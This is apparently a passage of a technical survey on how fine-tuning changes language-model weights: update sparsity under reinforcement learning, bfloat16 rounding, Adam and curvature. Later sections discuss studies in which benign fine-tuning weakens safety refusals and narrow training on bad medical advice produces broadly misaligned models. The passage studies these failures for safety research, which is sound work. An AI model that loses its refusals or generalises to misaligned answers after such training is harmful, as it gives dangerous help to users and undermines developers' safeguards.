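The evidence therefore supports the kernel view for short runs on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, in one fairly small model and on tasks close to pretraining. It is much weaker for long runs or for training that teaches a model something quite new. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang, who found in 2023 that no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training, when batches are large. Recalculating the gradients partway through a run might help, but the forecast would then require doing part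 of the training first.

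## What measurements show fine-tuning changes

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning shows directly which ones changed. Many developers publish both sets for their language models, and several groups have compared them since 2025. The results depend heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the version in which an automatic check supplies the score, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

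### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten public models trained with seven algorithms. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. The share of unchanged weights, or update sparsity, ranged from 68.5 to 96 per cent. It was 86 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even after about 8,000 training steps. In the SFT stages they examined, it was only 6 to 15 per cent.

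Fine-tuning changed a similar proportion of the weights in every layer except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changed weights were scattered within each weight matrix, so the matrix of changes had nearly full rank. LoRA, by contrast, changes every entry of a matrix but keeps the change at low rank.

To see whether the unchanged weights mattered, the researchers repeated two runs with those weights frozen from the start. The new models scored slightly better on average, and 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of their weights matched those of the original runs. These figures include the frozen weights, which match automatically. PRIME, one of the two algorithms, left 77 per cent of the weights unchanged in the public model trained with it. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in the PRIME run ended at the same values when it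 was repeated.

Different runs tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 60.5 per cent of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent expected by chance. When the runs also differed in data set and algorithm, the overlap was 59 per cent, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues think few weights change mainly because the training data resemble what the model would already write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7 per cent unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Removing gradient clipping and the penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference. The evidence is suggestive, but some of the comparisons used public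 models whose learning rates and run lengths may also have differed.

### What bfloat16 can store

Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Between 1/64 and 1/32 the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight of 0.02 rounds to a new value only if it moves by more than half the gap, about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

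Suppose Adam trains a model for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If the gradients are pure noise, each weight typically moves by √1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is usually too little to change a stored value of 0.02. If a weight's gradient points the same way at every step, the weight moves by up to 10⁻³, or about eight times the gap between adjacent stored values.

| Size of the weight | Movement needed to change it | Share of such weights that noise alone changes |
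|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000008 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 0.00006 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.00012 | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, so that small steps add up. A program that kept only the bfloat16 values would lose even the steady movement of a weight of 0.02, because rounding would erase each step.

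Rounding may also explain the normalisation layers. Their weights usually start at 1, where a weight has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. Even a steady gradient wouldn't move it that far in this example.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes in weights below about 0.002, because the gaps between storable values are smaller for smaller weights. They counted a weight as changed whenever its stored value differed, and found that SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged, while RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent unchanged. In the fairest comparison, where two models started from the same Qwen3-14B weights and reached similar maths scores, the unchanged share was 18.8 per cent after SFT and 68.3 per cent after RLVR.

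When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, though they give no figures for this test. They also report that Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that using float32 weights removed most of the sparsity but did not improve task performance. Many weights that look unchanged in bfloat16 have therefore moved by less than the format can represent.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, confirmed this by looking at single steps. They trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with RLVR at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent had the same bfloat16 value after the step as before it. The weights are therefore not standing still for lack of a gradient. (The 99 per cent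 applies to one step. Over a whole run, many more weights change, because different weights cross a rounding boundary at different steps.)

### How many weights would noise change?

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate the sparsity of a run with no signal. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve around zero with a median size of 0.01, which is close to what Miahi and Belilovsky measured in Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose also that each weight takes an independent random walk under Adam, and that we round the result to bfloat16.

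| Learning rate | Steps | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 74% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 58% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 41% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 8% |

The first three results fall within the range that Zhu and colleagues measured for RLVR. Their lowest figures, 36 and 38 per cent, came from models trained for unusually long, including one for over 3,000 steps. The last result falls within their range for SFT, which typically uses higher learning rates. A tenfold difference in learning rate could therefore produce the whole difference between the two methods, even if the gradients were equally random in both.

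The calculation means that sparsity alone is weak evidence of a special mechanism in reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that the real changes were random, and the public models may have used different settings from those in the table. It also matches DeepSeek-R1-Zero poorly. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, noise alone would leave about 28 per cent of the weights unchanged after 8,000 steps, but the measured figure is 86 per cent. The calculation doesn't include curvature, so even a match with the measured figures would not support the part of diffusion theory that connects noise to the Hessian.

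### Why different runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and several algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one block of the network that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. The average was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The changed weights formed bands along the rows or columns of the attention matrices. These bands appeared early in a run and stayed in place.

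The researchers conclude that the pretrained model steers training towards particular weights. But their estimate of the overlap expected by chance assumes that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change, whereas rounding makes small weights much more likely to change than large ones. If the smaller half of the weights each changed with probability 0.88 and the larger half with probability 0.32, two independent runs would overlap by 0.58. Weight size could therefore explain the amount of overlap, but it explains the bands only if small weights also cluster in certain rows and columns.

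A further experiment changed the weights without changing the model's outputs. In an attention layer, one matrix produces a list of numbers that another matrix takes as input. Zhu and colleagues rotated that list in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and adjusted the second matrix to cancel the rotation. In one of the layers, they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. After training, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run was at chance level in the two altered layers and still high in the rest.

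They describe this as disrupting the model's geometry, and take the result as strong causal evidence that geometry steers the updates. However, the rotation doesn't change any curvature and, as the last section explained, wouldn't alter the path of plain SGD. It does change which stored numbers are small and how Adam scales the steps. The experiment is good evidence that where the changes occur depends on how the model stores its weights, but it can't separate an effect of curvature from the effects of rounding and Adam.

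### Does RLVR avoid high curvature?

Zhu and colleagues explain RLVR updates with three causes: each step changes the model's behaviour only slightly, the pretrained model's geometry steers the step towards flat directions, and bfloat16 hides the smallest parameter changes.

For the first cause, they measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately

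KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix from the first section, computed on the model's own outputs. If a step may change the outputs by at most K, it can move at most √(2K/λ) along a direction in which F has eigenvalue λ. For K = 0.001, that is 0.014 where λ = 10 and 1.4 where λ = 0.001. Common RLVR algorithms limit the change even without an explicit penalty, because they ignore the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates.

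This limit allows long moves along flat directions, but it doesn't cause them. The bound on total movement also requires every eigenvalue of F to be above some positive number in the directions the update uses. If RLVR moves the weights along nearly flat directions, that number is tiny and the bound barely limits the total movement.

The argument for the second cause uses singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix amplifies inputs in different directions. After RLVR, the largest singular values were almost the same and their directions barely rotated. Both changed much more after SFT. But any sufficiently small update leaves these values and directions nearly unchanged, whatever the update's own direction. The theorem that Zhu and colleagues cite limits the rotation to the size of the update divided by the gap between singular values. Showing that RLVR updates tend to lie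 in certain directions would require comparing them with SFT updates of the same size.

The evidence about curvature is also indirect. The researchers judged that finding the high-curvature directions of a model that writes long answers would take too much computation, so they used "principal weights" as a proxy. They found these weights by approximating each matrix using only its largest singular values and selecting the largest entries of the result. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights badly damaged a model's reasoning. RLVR changed them less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

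Rounding would produce the same pattern if principal weights tend to be large, which seems likely. Removing the small weights from the principal set reduced the overlap further, which rounding would also produce because the remaining weights are larger. A better control would compare principal weights with other weights of equal size.

Freezing experiments give more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR but let only some of its weights change. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

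| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result, as the theory predicts. But the differences are modest, and training only the small weights worked nearly as well as training all of them. Rounding would favour the small weights here too, since a small change to a weight affects the model's calculations only if it changes the rounded value.

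PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the largest singular directions, often collapsed during RLVR at learning rates where ordinary LoRA stayed stable. These directions may well be sensitive. However, PiSSA's matrices also start with larger entries, so the same learning rate can produce a larger change.

I think the evidence shows that RLVR makes small changes that largely preserve the main structure of each matrix, but it doesn't yet show that RLVR avoids high curvature. One could test this by computing ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², the average curvature along the actual update Δ, and comparing the result for RLVR with the results for SFT and for random changes with the same distribution across weights. The test requires only multiplying the Hessian H by one vector, without finding any eigendirections. Granziol and Juarev ran this kind of computation on a 120-billion-parameter model.

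### The optimiser and the objective

The choice of optimiser strongly affects how many weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained models with RLVR using several optimisers. For Qwen3-8B on maths, AdamW left 91.3 per cent of the weights unchanged and plain SGD left 99.99 per cent unchanged, with similar average test scores (55.6 and 55.8). The difference comes from Adam's rescaling of each weight's gradient, not from momentum. RMSprop, which rescales but has no momentum, left 86.5 per cent unchanged, while SGD with momentum left 99.99 per cent unchanged.

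Without rescaling, weights with small gradients change too little to be detected. The SGD figure may be somewhat too high, because the study again used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which would have missed small changes to small weights. Still, the contrast is good evidence that the same task and objective can produce very different counts of changed weights.

The training objective probably matters because it affects the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient. If a model generates outputs with probability p, the average of ∇log p over those outputs is zero, because the probabilities sum to 1. Training on them therefore has a signal only if some outputs score better than others and their gradients differ consistently. SFT on text from another source has a signal wherever the model's probabilities differ from those in the text. This fits the finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers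 changes few weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the running average of past gradients and the next gradient. It was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RLVR. The SFT figure is surprisingly high for gradients from separate batches, but if it is typical, the steps in SFT mostly add up while those in RLVR mostly cancel. Over 1,000 steps of Adam, a weight would then move about 30 times as far in SFT as in RLVR.

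Update sparsity therefore seems to depend mainly on the learning rate, the optimiser and the number format, while the objective affects how consistently the gradients point the same way. Diffusion theory predicts how far noise spreads the weights over time, which helps explain why longer runs change more of them. But to predict what share of the weights change, we also need to account for Adam's rescaling and the gaps between bfloat16 values.

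### Nearly straight paths

A similarity near zero doesn't rule out a steady signal. If every weight's average gradient were 6 per cent of its noise, the expected similarity would be only about 0.015, but in 1,000 steps the signal would move a weight of 0.02 far enough to change its stored value. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for such a signal in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, where they trained three Qwen models on maths problems for 500 steps and saved the weights at every step.

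For each weight matrix, a single direction was fitted to the changes from the starting weights across all steps. The change after t steps is roughly cₜv, where v is a fixed pattern of changes across the matrix and cₜ is a number that varies over time. Replacing the real path with this approximation preserved most of the improvement in maths scores. For most matrices, cₜ also grew almost linearly, with an R² above 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

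Wei and colleagues call these paths rank one. This is compatible with the full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because the fixed pattern v can be a full-rank matrix.

The last section's movement formula predicts a straight path in flat directions, where the slope hardly changes during a run. However, a random walk also looks simple under this analysis, because every later position includes all the earlier steps. In one example, the main direction accounted for 81.4 per cent of the variance in the first five directions. A random walk in a space with very many dimensions would give about 84 per cent, and a straight line would fit its main component with an R² of about 0.96. The variance share is therefore no evidence of a signal, and the straight-line fit is only slightly better than a random walk would produce.

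The extrapolation tests are much stronger evidence, because the past steps of a random walk don't predict its future steps. Wei and colleagues fitted the direction and the line to the first part of a run, then calculated the later weights without further training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they used the first 75 steps. The model's maths score was 64.0 per cent before training, 79.6 per cent with the weights calculated for step 100 and 85.6 per cent with those for step 500, compared with 85.5 per cent in the real run. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the five main directions instead of one lowered the score at step 500 from 71.6 to 70.6 per cent, which suggests the extra directions contained mostly noise.

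The method was tested only on three Qwen models, using maths problems and a single algorithm. Wei and colleagues note that a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues disputes that the movement has to be linear. Straight-line extrapolation can also fail over longer distances. When the researchers used 50 training steps of Qwen3-8B-Base to calculate the weights for step 1,000, the score fell to 22.7 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent for the untrained model. This is consistent with the diffusion theory, because even a small curvature eventually changes the slope, and the effect of any error in the estimated direction grows with distance.

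## Whether curvature predicts which behaviours fine-tuning alters

A company that releases a language model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. When customers fine-tune the model on their own data, it sometimes stops refusing, even though the data have nothing to do with safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 100 school maths problems and gave it 520 harmful requests. Another model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the average rose from 1.24 to 3.42. Safety researchers want to predict which trained-in behaviours will survive fine-tuning, and curvature is an appealing predictor because anyone with the released weights can measure it.

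### How an unrelated task could reach sharp directions

Springer and colleagues measure a safe behaviour by the average log-probability the model gives to ideal answers. They assume that the released model's probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the safety loss (the fall in this average) is a KL divergence of approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the safety prompts.

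Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has eigenvalue 10 in 100 sharp directions and zero in all others. A move of length 1 along a sharp direction causes a safety loss of 5. A move of length 1 in a random direction causes an average loss of 0.0000005, because almost none of it lies along the sharp directions. If unrelated data moved the weights in a random direction, the refusals should survive.

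To explain why they often don't, Springer and colleagues propose an "alignment instability condition" with three parts:

1. **Few sharp directions:** the safe behaviour is sensitive to movement in only a small number of directions.
2. **Orthogonal start:** the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component along those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the vector Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, does have a component along them.

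Under full-batch descent with infinitely small steps, the weights after a short time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³)

The weights move along the sharp directions by an amount proportional to t², because −tg has no component along them but ½t²Hg does. The safety loss should therefore grow as t⁴.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how fine-tuning can change a weight even when the fine-tuning loss initially has zero slope along it. Let the safety loss be 5a² and the fine-tuning loss be −b + 0.1ab, starting from a = b = 0. At first, only b moves. Once b has grown, the term 0.1ab gives the fine-tuning loss a slope along a. With a learning rate of 0.01, a reaches −0.05 after 100 steps and −0.2 after 200. Between those steps, the safety loss rises from 0.0125 to 0.2, a factor of 16.

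Without the term 0.1ab, a would never move. More generally, on a quadratic loss with an orthogonal start, the coupling is zero if eigendirections of the fine-tuning loss span the sharp safety directions. There is no reason to expect two different losses to share eigendirections in this way, so some coupling seems likely in real models, though how much is an open question.

This mechanism doesn't need gradient noise, but noise along *a* would also increase the safety loss. If the noise has variance 0.001, it adds an average of about 0.00005*t* after *t* steps, which is more than the bending path adds for roughly the first 16 steps.

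### What the theorems prove

Springer and colleagues' theorems don't establish their claim that the damage is "structurally inevitable" under their condition. The error in the estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ can be as large as the cube of the whole movement, including movement in flat directions. That movement grows as t, so the error can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

The error can cancel nearly all the damage. If the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the safety loss is 5(a + 0.05b²)², the Fisher matrix at the start is unchanged, so all three parts of the condition still hold. The path still bends, with a close to −0.05b², but the safety loss is now zero along the curve a = −0.05b². After 200 steps the safety loss is about 0.00002, compared with 0.2 before.

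In this example the sharp direction rotates as b grows, and the path bends with it. An appendix to the paper allows for rotation and requires the coupling to outweigh it, but the paper doesn't measure either. The theorems therefore describe one way unrelated training could damage safety. Whether it does so in a given model depends on both the curvature at the starting point and the safety loss away from it.

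The paper also concludes that keeping updates out of the sharp directions isn't enough. In the two-weight example, a defence that checked only the first gradient would fail, but one that removed the a component from every gradient would keep a at zero. That second defence would fail only if the sharp directions changed, and Springer and colleagues acknowledge that projections could work if they tracked those changes.

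### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested whether safety depends on few directions by computing gradients on 100 safe answers, compressing them to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, and building the Fisher matrix from them. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But if each answer contributes one gradient, this matrix can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the model. The Hessians of most trained networks also have a similar spectrum, so the result doesn't show anything special about safety.

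They then fine-tuned two models on seven data sets. The table gives the average harmfulness for five of them.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
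| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The overlap score for each run, ΔᵀFΔ, uses the actual change in the weights, Δ. When all the weights could change, the score was generally higher for the data sets that did more damage. But it didn't flag the selected instructions, and it didn't track harmfulness under LoRA.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It can be used that way, but only after fine-tuning is finished, because computing it requires Δ. The score also rises with the size of the update, so a data set could score highly just because it moved the weights further. It doesn't measure curvature coupling, the new part of the theory, and the experiments didn't test the t⁴ law either.

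The researchers reply that LoRA may need a second-order score, and that computing the necessary curvature would take too long. But Hg requires only one Hessian-vector product, which is feasible even for very large models. One could then project Hg onto the sharpest safety directions and compare the results across data sets before training on any of them.

### Does unrelated training really start out orthogonal?

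He, Xia and Henderson selected 100 harmless instructions from a standard instruction set by matching their gradients to those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights on these instructions raised its harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random ones. This suggests that training on some harmless data affects safety from the first step. Gradient similarity is a first-order measure, so the result doesn't require the training path to bend.

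*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of weight updates from helpful and harmful training. It found that they overlapped strongly, with no separate set of directions for safety. Defences that filter out updates in the safety directions would therefore also block ordinary learning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also treats safety and ordinary learning as entangled, but tries to separate them by rewriting the weights in new coordinates.

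Springer and colleagues could answer that their theory only needs safety to be sensitive to a few directions, and that other skills may be sensitive to the same ones. But if ordinary learning uses those directions, its gradient probably has a component along them from the start. In that case, which their paper also covers, the movement grows as t and the damage as t² without any need for curvature coupling.

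Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that such geometric accounts don't show how weight changes affect output probabilities. Their account uses the kernel view and assumes that the kernel stays relatively stable. Training on new text raises the scores of the words in that text and lowers the scores of other words in proportion to their current probability. If a model starts nearly all its refusals with the same word, that word's score therefore falls the most.

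In their simplest case, where the kernel treats every word as unrelated to every other, the push on safe answers that comes from the model's own probabilities is

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

Here p is the probability of a safe answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each next word within safe and unsafe answers respectively. Suppose p is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings. If every refusal starts the same way, the push is −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, it is −0.08. This predicts that narrower training makes a behaviour easier to reverse, and experiments by Huang and colleagues were consistent with that. It also explains, without reference to sharp directions, how harmless data could weaken refusals.

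### Small movements can have large effects

Fine-tuning that hardly moves the weights can still change unrelated behaviour, as Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to affect.

Suppose the outputs for a training input and an unrelated input both have gradients of length 10 with respect to the weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The shortest weight change that raises the first output by 1 has length 0.1, and it raises the other output by 0.5, as in the kernel view. If both gradients have length 100, the weights only need to move 0.01, but the other output still rises by 0.5. This spillover depends on the angle between the gradients and their relative lengths, so the distance the weights move is a poor predictor of it.

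The theorem extends this to several training examples and to nonlinear models. If fine-tuning starts with errors r and removes them by gradient descent on squared loss, then

spillover ≥ constant × (γ‖r‖/σ)²

The number σ is the most that a unit move in the weights can change the outputs on the training examples, so the weights must move at least about ‖r‖/σ to remove the errors. When there are few examples and the gradients stay nearly fixed, almost all of this movement is a combination of the training examples' gradients. The tangent-space overlap γ, as Awasthi and colleagues call it, is the smallest typical change that a unit move along any such combination causes on the other inputs. Because γ is set by the least harmful combination, the guarantee weakens as examples are added.

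For squared loss, γ² is the smallest curvature of the main part of the Hessian on the other inputs along any of those combinations. The only relevant curvature here is therefore the curvature for the behaviour one wants to preserve, measured along the directions that fine-tuning uses.

The experiments used artificial data from two groups, A and B, with each input a sequence of five lists of 80 numbers. Each group lay close to a set of six directions, and the researchers varied how many directions the groups shared. After training a model on both groups, they changed the targets for 32 examples from A, fine-tuned for 50 steps with Adam, and measured the change on B. In a small attention network, the average change was 0.0062 when the groups shared no directions and 0.1493 when they shared all six. The results were similar for a linear model.

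Penalising movement away from the starting weights made the attention network's weights change much less, but spillover remained large when the groups shared many directions. In another test, outputs changed more for inputs further from the fine-tuning examples. This shows that distance between inputs is a poor guide to which outputs fine-tuning changes, although the result is automatic in the linear model, where tripling an input triples the change in its output.

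Awasthi and colleagues suggest that overlap could explain unexpected changes in language models, but say this needs more detailed study. Their experiments support the theorem's narrower point that a small update isn't necessarily safe. A sparse update isn't necessarily safe either, because changing few stored weights can still change many outputs. However, a change in outputs needn't change behaviour. For example, a model that becomes slightly less likely to refuse a request will usually still refuse it.

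*RL's Razor* (2025) scored several measures of weight and output changes by how well they predicted the loss of old skills after fine-tuning, with 1 being a perfect score. The total size of the weight changes scored 0.34, and weighting the changes by the Fisher matrix raised this to 0.58. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task scored 0.96.

Curvature therefore improved on raw distance but did much worse than comparing outputs. This gap may come from the approximation, since ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the KL divergence only for small changes. The advantage of comparing outputs may also be smaller in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance across several models, methods and data sets. Both measures require the fine-tuned model, so neither can be used to make predictions before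 fine-tuning.

### Why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow field can make a model behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is about why training doesn't produce a model that behaves badly only in that field. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

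The researchers first tried to confine the bad advice to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but once the general misalignment had vanished, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. They succeeded only when they added a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other subjects. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

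They compared narrow and general solutions for three small additions to one layer: a fixed vector added to its activations, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. They rescaled each addition to find its best size, then mixed it with random orthogonal noise.

- The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, usually with a smaller addition.
- At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose faster.
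- When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

The general solution has a lower loss than the narrow one, so ordinary gradient descent is enough to explain why training finds it and returns to it, without a preference for flat minima. The noise test also doesn't isolate curvature, because the noise was proportional to the size of the addition. If the narrow addition is 1.5 times as large as the general one, the same proportion of noise raises its loss 2.25 times as much, even when the curvature is identical.

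Efficiency is the stronger part of the explanation. A solution that lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights tends to have a steep slope leading towards it, so training from the original weights should make progress towards it early. But the researchers could measure the two solutions' efficiency only after training both, so efficiency explains the result but does not yet predict which narrow data sets will cause broad misbehaviour.

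One commenter asked why a generally bad model should be better at giving bad medical advice than a model trained to do only that. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Even rare failures can raise the average log loss a lot. For example, if the general model always gives the target word a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.55 when it recognises the question and 0.001 when it doesn't, and it fails on 2 per cent of questions, its average loss is 0.72, even though it does better on the other 98 per cent.

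The commenter replied that models are very good at recognising medical questions. The researcher had presented the idea only as a possibility. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice after being given short instructions to be subtly misaligned. A model may learn that general instruction more easily than a rule that applies only to medicine. On this view, how the data was produced matters as much as the shape of the loss.

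### Are random changes harmless?

Much of the movement that gradient noise causes can be in nearly flat directions of the fine-tuning loss. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, give a reason to doubt that such movement is harmless. They added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the altered models did better than the original on some task, and the share that did so increased with model size.

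Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to a model's parameters on seven tasks in maths, programming, writing and chemistry. Changes that helped with one task often hurt others, and this specialisation increased with model size. As a replacement for ordinary fine-tuning, they made up to 5,000 random changes, kept the best 50 resulting models and combined their answers by voting. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, though running 50 models takes more computation per answer.

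Some of the gains were superficial. On school maths problems, the vote raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7 per cent. Of that gain, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong.

Gan and Isola point out that the pretraining loss can be flat even where the losses on individual tasks are steep. If a change in the weights lowers the loss on one task by as much as it raises the loss on another, their average stays the same. So a flat average loss doesn't show that random movement of the weights will leave each behaviour unchanged.

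The large number of weights doesn't provide much protection either. In the earlier example, a random move caused almost no safety loss, but its total length was fixed at 1. Noise moves every weight, so the total length of the move grows with the number of weights. If each weight moves by a random amount with standard deviation s, the average safety loss is ½s² times the trace of F, however many weights there are. With the example's trace of 1,000 and s = 0.005, the average safety loss is 0.0125, which is 25,000 times the figure for a random move of length 1.

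Still, 0.005 is a large change, about half the size of a typical weight in a model like Qwen2.5-7B. Noise in 1,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves each weight by about 0.0003. At that size, the average safety loss in the example is about 0.00005, 250 times smaller than with a change of 0.005. If a behaviour's loss has a slope at the starting weights, random movement has a first-order effect, which shrinks only about 16-fold.

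Gan and Isola also picked the best of thousands of random changes, whereas nobody selects the noise in a fine-tuning run. None of their tasks tested refusals. Repeating the experiment with random changes of 0.0003 and counting how often the altered models answer harmful requests would show directly whether noise of the size found in fine-tuning can weaken refusals.
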